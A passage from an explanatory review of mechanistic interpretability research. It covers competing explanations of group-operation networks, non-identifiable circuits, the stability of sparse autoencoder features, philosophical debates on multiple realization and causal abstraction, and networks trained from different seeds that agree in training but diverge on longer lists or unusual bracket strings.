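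Real networks also use other subgroups. Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S5 to find the one whose cosets best matched each neuron's values in 128 networks trained on S5. They did the same for 100 networks trained on permutations of six objects. More than 99 percent of the neurons passed their test, and the values of most of these hardly varied within a coset. Removing the neurons that failed left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and lowered it to 99 and 98 percent in the other two.

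The coset account also predicted the effects of altering the networks. Reversing the signs of one permutation's contributions should stop matching values from canceling out, and it lowered accuracy to zero. Reversing the signs of both permutations' contributions should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100 percent. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should remove the ambiguity of a zero output, and the loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

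### Why the same evidence fitted two algorithms

Chughtai and colleagues had relied partly on the logits, which matched the traces that their matrix algorithm predicts. A network that uses the cosets described above would in effect count how many cosets a candidate answer shares with the right one. That is the number of letters the candidate puts in the right place, which is one more than its trace in the standard representation:

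| Candidate answer | Logit from the trace | Logit from counting cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong by one swap | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong by a rotation of three letters | 1 | 2 |

Since the difference is the same in every row, both columns give the same probabilities. In this idealized case, no measurement of the outputs can tell the two algorithms apart.

The embeddings are equally ambiguous. The neuron in the example assigns the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 to five cosets. Any assignment whose values add up to zero, as these do, is a combination of the entries in the standard representation's matrices. A search for representations will therefore find the standard one in this neuron, even though the neuron receives only one number from each permutation, not a four-by-four matrix.

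The matrix algorithm differs from the coset circuit in that its hidden layer computes the product of two matrices. Chughtai and colleagues found that removing this product from that layer ruined performance. But whether E comes first after both permutations is a combination of the product's entries, so removing the product would also remove the information that a coset circuit needs. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation.

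### An account that combines the two

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, showed that both teams had described real properties of the same neurons. In all 100 S5 networks they trained, each neuron used a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and took constant values on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found. But neither team had explained how the neurons work together.

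The neuron in the example assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtracts the number for place k from the number for place j. The coset account allows every neuron to use different numbers, but Wu and colleagues found that in many networks, all the neurons for a representation use the same numbers. They also found that each circuit covers every possible pairing, which for the standard representation means at least one neuron for each of the 25 combinations of a letter and a place.

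In such a circuit, the active neurons give each candidate answer a penalty based on its combinations of letters and places. The right answer's penalty is zero because each of those neurons has a sum of zero. In the example, every wrong answer has a penalty of at least 2. The penalty depends on how the answer is wrong but not on which two permutations the network received, so checking one question is enough to check all 120 × 120 = 14,400.

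The combined account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found the standard representation more often than standard-sign, although both have four dimensions. A complete circuit requires at least 25 neurons for the standard representation but at least 100 for standard-sign.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each network:

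1. Use the explanation to build an idealized version of the network.
2. Calculate the right answer's lead over the wrong answers in the idealized network.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's errors could reduce that lead.
4. Count the questions for which the lead is greater than the limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

A wrong explanation can produce a weak guarantee, but not one above the true accuracy. The researchers already knew that the networks were 100 percent accurate, because they could run all 14,400 questions in 2.2 seconds. They wanted to find out whether the explanation captured enough of the network to imply this accuracy with less computation. Calculating the guarantee took 0.75 seconds.

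The guarantee was at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks and zero for most of the others. The coset account alone gave zero for every network, because the calculation has to assume the worst case for everything that account doesn't specify. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic, so the zeros don't refute the coset account. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, since it doesn't explain what the ReLUs do.

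The other 55 networks fall short of a 95 percent guarantee for two reasons. On inspection, 45 of them did not fit the combined account. These 45 must have had almost no guaranteed accuracy, since the 55 networks that did fit had an average guarantee of 91.7 percent, which is enough to produce the overall average of 50.4 percent. The remaining networks, about ten, fit the account but still had a guarantee below 95 percent, probably because the limit in step 3 was too loose.

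In some of the 45 networks that departed from the pattern, the neurons didn't all use the same numbers for the five places. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. Others lacked some of the pairings. Wu and colleagues speculate that this second group approximates the full sum in another way, but they don't fully understand either group.

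Most of the shortfall therefore seems to reflect real differences between networks, not just loose calculations. Wu and colleagues trained all 100 networks on the same task from random starting weights and analyzed them in the same way, so differences in analysis can't explain the split. But the networks that don't fit still have neurons that match cosets and single representations, so they may have untidy versions of the same circuit rather than a different algorithm.

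The guarantees are more informative than the earlier interventions, which could have disproved the coset account but whose results are only weak evidence for it. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so these networks can't be using cosets as the S5 networks do. The results still went in the same direction. Reversing one set of signs lowered accuracy to zero, reversing both left it above 99 percent, and replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045.

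### Many explanations of one small network

The S5 dispute is an example of non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit the available evidence and criteria equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how common this is in networks small enough that the researchers could list the possible explanations. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

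They tried two strategies. One was to find a circuit that computes XOR by itself and then assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron. The other was to start with a formula for XOR and look for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. To test whether neurons matched the formula, they swapped in activations from another input, as He and colleagues had done, and compared the output with the formula's prediction.

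Both strategies gave many perfect results:

| What they counted in one network | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Valid interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Perfect matches between neurons and two candidate formulas | 159 |

The circuits and their interpretations alone come to about 45,500 explanations. The number is large partly because activations are continuous while logic gates have only two values. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. Two interpretations then fit every activation. The neuron is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does.

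As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training one network to compute several logic gates reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

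These counts don't show how much the explanations differ. Circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection are counted separately, and a formula found in two places is counted twice. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a circuit can easily pass by accident. Still, the result is a serious problem for comparisons between seeds, because two researchers who each choose one valid explanation from thousands will probably describe even identical networks differently.

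In their experiments, Méloux and colleagues could not narrow the possible explanations down to one by favoring simplicity or sparsity. They suggest using stricter criteria, or accepting several explanations if all of them help people predict and control the network. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) take the stricter approach with a method that divides a language model's weights into parts. For each input, they want the output to stay roughly the same when any combination of the parts labeled unnecessary is removed, including the most damaging combinations.

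### Different circuits from the same language model

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can analyze the same model more than once. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this with five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the models read a sequence of random words that began to repeat and had to predict the next word. They used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a mixture of all four. For each of the five conditions, they drew three separate samples of words.

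They used an algorithm called ACDC, which goes through a model's connections and removes those that hardly affect the output. It produced 75 circuits, 15 for each model. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either:

| Model size | Overlap, same frequency band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|
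| 70 million weights | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In the largest model, two circuits for the same task and words from the same frequency band had an overlap of only 0.385. Using words from different bands lowered the overlap by a further 0.019. This drop was statistically distinguishable from zero, as it was in every model, but it was about the size of the ordinary variation between repeated runs.

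Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits do. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions 81 to 97 percent as much as on the condition they came from. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' accuracy. The researchers conclude that the circuits look different but perform the same computation.

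The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorized answer after another. Ablation showed that the two rules depended on different components in six of these models. In all six, their method found circuits that differed in both structure and function. However, their tests on Pythia treated each attention head and each block of neurons as a single unit, so they could have missed differences inside a head or block.

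Some variation within a model does seem to be real. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the wording, complexity or subject of a task without changing the task itself. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on others. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other's variant. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in seven.

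One task that Rai and colleagues studied was to remember which object is in which box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions, where 1 means it matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than a model with the whole circuit ablated. It scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The researchers take such failures as evidence that a model can have several mechanisms for one task.

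This evidence is convincing for large drops like that one and weaker for small ones. Rai and colleagues counted a drop as a failure only if it was larger than the variation from resampling the test examples. That accounts for chance in the choice of test examples, but not for how a circuit changes when researchers rerun the discovery method on new examples of the same variant. Overlap between circuits was also a poor guide to whether they worked on each other's variants. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one.

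A single circuit can also mask two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran their circuit discovery method on Llama-3.1-8B with an equal mixture of arithmetic and box questions, and the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found for each task separately scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on the other task's questions. The combined circuit's good scores therefore didn't show that the model handled both kinds of question in the same way.

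The discovery method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two discovery methods to the same models and tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. If two teams studied different seeds with different methods, their circuits would probably look very different even if the models worked in the same way.

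The same study shows how a method can make models look more similar than they are. When Li and Subramani built circuits from whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, they found mostly the same components from one example of a task to the next. But ablating another task's circuit often did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to a task but much less consistent. A typical task circuit covered only about 4 percent of the neurons found for each example. Two seeds could therefore seem to share a mechanism when compared by whole-component circuits, because the method picks out parts that the models use for almost everything.

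### Different features from the same model

Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train on a model's activations. It learns a list of directions and rebuilds each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few of those directions. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature, such as whether a text is about tennis. But the autoencoder's own seed, size and training data can all affect which features it finds.

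Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, note that earlier studies had found different features when only the autoencoder's seed changed. They measured the effects of size and training data on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of several thousand numbers. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46°, but is stricter than it sounds because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

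About 70 percent of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 directions had a match in each of five larger autoencoders. When Peng and colleagues changed the autoencoders' training data instead, between 26 and 59 percent matched. The model was the same within each comparison, so all the mismatches came from the autoencoders.

Peng and colleagues think the model has a fixed set of basic features and that small autoencoders find the most common ones first. An autoencoder with too few directions can merge several features into one. For example, one direction in the smaller autoencoder responded to both mathematical transforms and the *Transformers* films, while a larger autoencoder had separate directions for them. On this view, the features that recur are good candidates for real features of the model. More common features were more likely to recur, as the theory predicts.

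Comparing two models is harder because the same direction can mean different things in each, so researchers can instead match features that respond to the same texts. By that measure, only 60 to 66 percent of the smaller autoencoder's features had a match in every larger one, even though the autoencoders were trained on the same model. A similar result for two seeds of a language model would therefore be weak evidence that the models have different features.

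### The control that a comparison between seeds needs

To show that two models differ, researchers need to show that the variation between them is greater than the variation their method produces on one model. They can analyze each model several times, with new samples of inputs and, where the method involves random choices, new seeds for the method, and then compare the results within each model with the results across models. For circuits like those in the largest Pythia model, the overlap between models would have to be below about 0.385, not just below 1, to indicate a difference.

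A comparison of two analyses of the same model should include every step used to compare different models, such as matching up the attention heads. Matching can introduce errors, and choosing the best-looking matches can exaggerate the similarity. To measure both effects, researchers can shuffle the head labels in one analysis and try to match the heads to those in the other.

Claims that two models share a mechanism also need a control. The two models' circuits for one task should resemble each other more than either resembles the circuits for other tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues' test with the two cues is another useful check, since a method that can't detect a known difference can't show that two models are the same.

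Some differences between seeds in small networks are much larger than the variation from repeating an analysis on the same network. For example, the modular addition networks of Nanda and colleagues use different frequencies. An analysis of these networks can cover every possible input, so repeating it with the same method would give the same result. He and colleagues counted two or three attention heads depending on the GPT-2 seed, and this difference is less certain. Repeating the count with fresh samples of sentences for each seed would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

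## What makes two mechanisms the same

Even with complete and accurate descriptions of two networks, researchers would have to decide which differences between them matter. Much of the disagreement over whether the clock and the pizza are two algorithms or one is about this decision. Philosophers have debated a similar problem since the 1960s, mostly about minds and brains, and several of their arguments also apply to neural networks.

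### Multiple realization

In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) argued against the theory that every psychological state is a physical and chemical state of the brain. If pain were such a state, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in the same physical state when they are in pain, and no creature that can't feel pain could ever be in it. The theory would be false if even one psychological state, perhaps hunger, had different physical bases in mammals and octopuses, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a state existed. He admitted that evolution sometimes produces the same structure twice, as with the eyes of octopuses and mammals, which are almost identical although they evolved from different kinds of cells.

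Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state. A creature's functional organization can be described by a table that gives, for every combination of internal state and sensory input, the probability of each next state and each action. Two creatures that fit the same table have the same functional organization, whatever their bodies are made of. Putnam thought that similar behavior was a reason to suspect similar functional organization, but "a much weaker reason" to suspect similar physical details. He also noted that one physical system can fit many tables, so its functional organization depends on which description is chosen.

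Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to economics and other sciences. Gresham's law is roughly that bad money drives out good, and it applies to all monetary exchanges, whether people pay with wampum, dollar bills or signed checks. A physical description covering every exchange would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated alternatives joined by "or". Fodor argued that whether the exchanges are physically similar has no bearing on whether the law is true. By the same reasoning, a general claim about how networks do addition could be true of networks whose weights have nothing in common.

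### The grain objection

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997, expanded in 1999), Bechtel and Mundale argued that examples of the same mental state in different kinds of brain depend on describing the mental state more coarsely than the brains. A human and an octopus share the state of hunger only if we describe it very coarsely, as something like a tendency to seek food, because they seek different foods in different ways. But philosophers describe the two brains finely enough for small differences to count. Bechtel and Mundale recommended using the same grain for both, in which case the mental states and the brain states are both the same at a coarse grain and both different at a fine one. They added that asking whether two things are the same makes little sense without saying in what respect.

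They also pointed to neuroscientists' use of other species. Korbinian Brodmann's map of the brain drew on 55 species, and researchers who want to understand human vision work mainly with macaques. Using other species to study the human brain would be strange if every species produced vision differently.

The objection works well for two of the modular addition networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from different seeds. The networks seem to do the same thing in different ways if we describe their behavior as "adding modulo 113" and their mechanisms by the exact frequencies they use. But a finer description of their behavior would include all 113 logits for each input, and these also differ between the two networks.

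But the grain objection fails for the two ReLU formulas for |x|, because no finer description of their behavior will distinguish them. Trained networks rarely match each other this exactly, so the objection may still apply to most cases researchers encounter.

### Shapiro's corkscrews

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Lawrence Shapiro (2000) proposed that two realizations of a function count as different only if they differ in properties that affect how they perform it. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with two geared wings count as different because they apply force to the cork in different ways. Two corkscrews that differ only in color don't, and neither do a steel one and an aluminum one, because both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork.

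Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change how a network works, but changing its frequencies is more than a superficial difference because the network uses them to compute the answer.

Shapiro then posed a dilemma for believers in multiple realization. If two things don't differ in the properties that matter, they are not different realizations. If they do differ, they probably have so little in common that any law covering both is "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice. Jaegwon Kim had made a similar argument in 1992. In interpretability, the dull law would be that two networks that add modulo 113 both do so, which researchers knew before they studied the networks' mechanisms.

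Aizawa and Gillett, in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, defend multiple realization by distinguishing the properties of a whole from those of its parts. Their example is a channel in a nerve cell that lets potassium through quickly and blocks other ions. This ability comes from the shapes and positions of the several proteins that form the channel. Different parts can therefore give two wholes exactly the same ability, so the wholes can belong to the same category even when their parts differ in ways that matter. The formulas for |x| support this point, but they don't fully answer the complaint about dull laws, because knowing that both networks compute |x| doesn't tell us what else they share.

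Aizawa and Gillett's evidence from real brains, like Trott's evidence on attention heads, covers position but not function. The layout of the regions that respond to lines at different angles varies from one macaque to another, but Aizawa and Gillett acknowledge that neuroscientists can't yet link such variation to particular psychological abilities.

Replying directly to Shapiro, Rosenberg argued in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* (2001) that evolution makes relevant differences very likely. Natural selection favors structures for their effects, so it doesn't favor one structure over another with the same effects. For example, most organisms store hereditary information in DNA, some viruses use RNA, and prions, the proteins that cause mad cow disease, pass on their shape without either.

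Training also selects for effects. But Rosenberg's argument relies partly on competing organisms that keep changing each other's environment over long periods. Training runs that differ only in seed share an architecture and a fixed target. His argument is a good reason to expect some variety among them, but it doesn't show how much variety to expect.

Shapiro later developed a stricter version of the test with Thomas Polger. Godman, in *Polger and Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book*, wonders whether the test is less suitable for natural systems because it fits corkscrews and watches so neatly. Neural networks fall between artifacts and natural systems. People choose the task, as they do for a corkscrew, but nobody designs the parts that form during training, so researchers must find by experiment which properties matter.

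### Marr's levels

David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels of analysis for a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps between them. The implementation level covers the physical system that carries out those steps. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this scheme to neural networks and place the multiplications by the weights, and the hardware that performs them, at the implementation level.

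The verdict on a single pair of networks can change from level to level. Here are the main network of Nanda and colleagues and the one they trained from seed 1:

| Level | Main network | Seed 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Adds modulo 113 | Adds modulo 113 | Same |
| Algorithm, without the frequencies | Clock with several circles | Clock with several circles | Same |
| Algorithm, with the frequencies | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | Different |
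| Implementation | One set of weights | Another set of weights | Different |

The algorithm takes up two rows because Marr's scheme doesn't specify how much detail an algorithm includes, so calling two networks the same "at the algorithmic level" is still ambiguous.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a more exact way to say that an algorithm describes a network. A researcher pairs each variable in the algorithm with some part of the network, along with a rule for translating the part's activations into values of the variable. The algorithm then has to meet two conditions:

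1. On every input, translating the network's activations gives the values that the algorithm's variables should have.
2. Changing a part of the network and then translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

The second condition matters because a network can contain a value without using it. For example, suppose two networks add three positive numbers, a, b and c. Network 1 computes (a + b) + c, with a hidden neuron that holds a + b. Network 2 computes a + (b + c), with a hidden neuron that holds b + c. We run both on the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and then run them again after replacing the hidden neuron's value with the one it has for 10, 20 and 30:

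| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron for 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Hidden neuron for 10, 20, 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Output for 1, 2, 3 after the replacement | 30 + 3 = 33 | 1 + 50 = 51 |

The algorithm (a + b) + c predicts 33, so it describes Network 1 correctly, while a + (b + c) predicts 51 and describes Network 2. A one-step algorithm that outputs a + b + c describes both networks because it has no intermediate variable that could be wrong.

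The result also depends on what counts as a part of the network. Suppose a researcher pairs the variable b + c with the two inputs b and c of Network 1. Replacing 2 and 3 with 20 and 30 changes the output to 1 + 20 + 30 = 51, which matches the prediction of a + (b + c). The wrong algorithm therefore passes the test, although no hidden neuron in Network 1 holds b + c. Requiring the parts to be hidden neurons rules out this pairing.

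Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, prove that if two networks count as equivalent whenever they share a description at some level, then any two networks with the same outputs on a task are equivalent. This is because a one-step algorithm from input to output describes both. Choosing a more detailed level doesn't help if any pairing of the networks' hidden values is allowed. When each network has at least one component that doesn't affect its output, a sufficiently complicated pairing rule can encode all the hidden values of one network in the idle component of the other. A useful definition of sameness therefore has to restrict both the level of description and the allowed pairings.

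### Comparing interpretations without finding them

Causal abstraction requires a researcher to propose an algorithm first, which is hard for most of what language models do. Sun and Toneva instead test whether two models share an interpretation without working out what it is. They define an interpretation as an algorithm at a chosen level of detail, and its implementations as the models it describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

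Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate the answer with a score they call congruity:

1. Find components in each model that don't matter to the behavior.
2. Alter these components to make variants that should have the same interpretation as the original.
3. Check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of another variant of the same model or to those of the other model. Similarity here means how well a linear formula can predict one set of activations from the other.
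4. Repeat this many times in both directions.

If the models share an interpretation, a variant of one model should be closer to that model's other variants only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If it is always closer to them, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose interpretations they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures. Four sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. One of the sorting procedures then checked whether odd and even numbers alternated, which rules out repeats in a sorted list. They made 100 transformers for each procedure, with different sizes and weights, and all 600 were at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between models with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between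 the sorting and counting ones, so it also reflected a broader similarity between procedures.

Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the two smaller GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of several sizes. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in training data and architecture, so their activations could differ even if their circuits were the same. Sun and Toneva couldn't explain why two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores.

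Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text with how it labels words by part of speech. These two tasks are quite different, yet the score was 0.48, higher than the average among the four sorting procedures. The score rose when the next token was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, as expected if predicting these tokens depends mainly on grammar.

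The method doesn't avoid choosing a level, either. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the alterations in step 2 determine the level of the comparison. They also prove an upper limit on the distance between two interpretations:

distance ≤ spread of the first + spread of the second + difference in activations + error terms

The spread of an interpretation is how much its implementations can differ from one another. A very abstract interpretation has a large spread, so similar activations guarantee little about whether two such interpretations are the same.

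None of these experiments compared models that differed only in seed. He and colleagues compared five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, and some needed an extra attention head at one threshold, so these models would be a good test. A high congruity score would suggest that the extra head is an implementation detail.

### Pluralism and failed generalizations

Comparing mechanisms requires a choice of level, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that no single level is the right one. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these as the true level. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation, while another explains the firing itself, perhaps by describing how channels in the cell open and close. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*,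 similarly holds that practical interests determine where such an explanation stops.

Williams and colleagues apply the pluralist view to sparse autoencoders, which find more or fewer features in the same model depending on their size. On this view, a long list of features and a short one can both be good, and researchers should judge them by how well they help people understand, predict and change what the model does. Researchers often treat the difference in length as a problem because they assume the model has one correct list.

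Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree, holding that each model has a unique underlying explanation in its own computations, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its steps match the model's activations layer by layer. This gives researchers a definite standard for judging explanations. But two networks that use different frequencies have different activations, and a layer-by-layer match doesn't show which of those differences a general theory of modular addition should ignore.

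The pluralist view also has a drawback, because it can make a generalization almost impossible to refute. Suppose a researcher finds that frequency 14 is essential in one network and then learns that the next network doesn't use it. The researcher can claim instead that both networks use a few frequencies. If a third network uses only one, the researcher can claim that all three use waves, and eventually that all three add. Each claim is true, but the last one describes only the networks' behavior, not their mechanisms.

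Pluralists can avoid this by requiring researchers to state the level of a claim before they examine the next network. Researchers could still choose whichever level suits their purpose. But the claim about frequency 14 would have failed, and the claim about a few frequencies would be a new one that needs its own test.

### A usable criterion

For a stated set of inputs and interventions, two networks have the same mechanism for a behavior if researchers can pair the parts of one with the parts of the other so that each intervention on one network has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the other, on every input. Researchers should decide in advance what counts as a part, which pairings to allow and how closely the effects must agree.

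The three-number networks show why the criterion has to specify the inputs. Suppose a and c are equal in every test. On the inputs 10, 20 and 10, the hidden neuron's value is 30 in both networks. If we move that value into a run on 1, 2 and 1, Network 1 computes 30 + 1 and Network 2 computes 1 + 30, so both output 31. The two networks have the same mechanism relative to these inputs and this intervention, but not once a and c can differ.

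Whether two mechanisms count as the same depends just as much on which parts researchers pair. Suppose researchers remove frequencies from Nanda and colleagues' main network and from their network with seed 1. The networks differ if researchers pair frequency 14 in one with frequency 14 in the other, but they match if researchers pair all the frequencies one network uses with all those the other uses.

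The best inputs and interventions for comparing two mechanisms depend on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose a developer has a tool that edits one chat model's refusal circuit and wants to reuse it on a second model. The developer should test that same edit, on inputs that include the kinds of requests the second model will receive.

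## Whether models that agree in training disagree on new inputs

Two networks with different mechanisms can both score perfectly in training and later disagree on new inputs if the training data contain few or no examples on which the mechanisms give different answers. Researchers have found this in sorting, bracket matching, language and speech tasks, including in networks that differed only in random seed.

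### Sorting longer lists

The clearest example comes from *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, which trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers in increasing order. Every run used the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights varied. All the networks the paper compared learned to sort lists of 16 perfectly.

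The researchers then removed the second attention layer. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent in one group of seeds and fell to about zero in the other, with hardly any seeds in between. They call the first group single-stage networks and the second two-stage networks. When they tested the intact networks on longer lists, the two-stage networks sorted them almost perfectly, while the single-stage networks made more mistakes as the lists grew.

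At each step, a sorting network has to find the smallest number that is larger than the one it has just written. In a single-stage network, the first attention layer gives most of its attention to that number but some to slightly larger ones. On lists of 16, about 3.6 numbers each receive more than 4 percent of the attention. The researchers think later parts of the network pick the right number from this shortlist. On lists of 128, the shortlist grows to about 8.7 numbers.

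In a two-stage network, the first layer mainly handles small gaps between one number and the next in sorted order, and the second mainly handles large ones. In many of these networks, removing the second attention layer ruined the list as a whole but did no harm at steps where the gap was 1. When the researchers forced each layer to attend to a number they chose, only the second layer's attention reliably controlled the answer at large gaps.

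At medium gaps, the first layer seems to supply a rough upper limit for the second, which searches between the current number and that limit. At typical gaps, the second layer attended most to the correct number about 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the first.

This division of labor matters on long lists because their gaps are smaller. If a list has K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, the average gap is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers, about 2 for 128, and exactly 1 for 256. Single-stage networks have trouble with small gaps, which are rare in lists of the length they were trained on.

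A short list can reveal the same weakness if its numbers are consecutive, such as 41 to 72 in a shuffled order. Among networks trained on lists of 32 numbers, the two-stage networks got every step right on these consecutive lists, while the single-stage networks got 89 percent right. At that rate, a single-stage network would sort only about 3 percent of such lists without a mistake if its errors were independent. A random training list of this length has about a 1 in 10³⁹ chance of being consecutive, so the problem did not show up in the training loss.

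Training on longer lists helped single-stage networks sort consecutive numbers, and those trained on lists of length 64 did so perfectly. But training on long lists also made networks fail on large gaps between numbers, which they had rarely seen.

The pattern reversed when the task was to find the smallest number in a list. Single-stage networks did better on long lists than two-stage networks, which use both layers. Two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. They handled repeated numbers better than single-stage networks, but this helped less on long lists.

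The pattern in sorting also depended on the architecture. With two attention heads per layer, networks that didn't need their second layer sorted long lists too. So removing the second layer shows which kind of solution a network has, but researchers still have to find out which inputs that solution handles badly and how common those inputs will be.

### Counting brackets or checking nesting

In the sorting task, the inputs that separated the two solutions were extremely rare in training. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, left such inputs out completely. They trained transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was valid, on data that fitted either of two rules. One rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires correct nesting, so that each closing bracket matches an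 earlier opening one.

| String | Equal numbers | Correctly nested | Kind of string in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | yes | yes | yes |
| (()( | no | no | yes |
| )( | yes | no | no |

The researchers trained 270 networks that differed in depth, number of heads, strength of weight decay and seed. All reached at least 99 percent accuracy on held-out strings of the same kinds as the training strings. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. Most networks fell into two clusters, one that accepted nearly all of these strings and one that rejected most of them.

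A small third cluster of networks used a rule that nobody had planned for, accepting a string if its first symbol was an opening bracket. They couldn't have been using this rule on ordinary strings, because it accepts half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that it comes from a circuit that forms early in training and is later suppressed, but only on familiar inputs. All the networks in this cluster had one layer and were trained without weight decay.

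No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the other settings and often on the seed.

Li and colleagues could partly predict which rule a network would follow by looking inside it while it processed ordinary strings. In some networks, an attention head distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones so far, which a network would need to do to check nesting. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings.

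But some of these heads didn't help networks follow the nesting rule. When the researchers made all attention uniform, networks with one type of head followed the rule less often, as expected, but networks with the other, more common type followed it more often. Heads of the more common type therefore interfered with the rule, even though their presence was a sign that a network followed it.

Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by just 0.6 percent on average but had large effects on the new ones. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. Ablation studies that use only ordinary inputs may therefore miss components that matter a great deal on other inputs.

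### Steering a run toward one solution

If training can end in either of two solutions, a developer can train many networks and keep the ones that pass a further test. It is cheaper to make the preferred solution more likely from the start. In the sorting study, small changes to the size of the starting weights were enough:

| Scale of first layer's starting weights | Scale of second layer's starting weights | Share of two-stage networks |
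|---|---|---|
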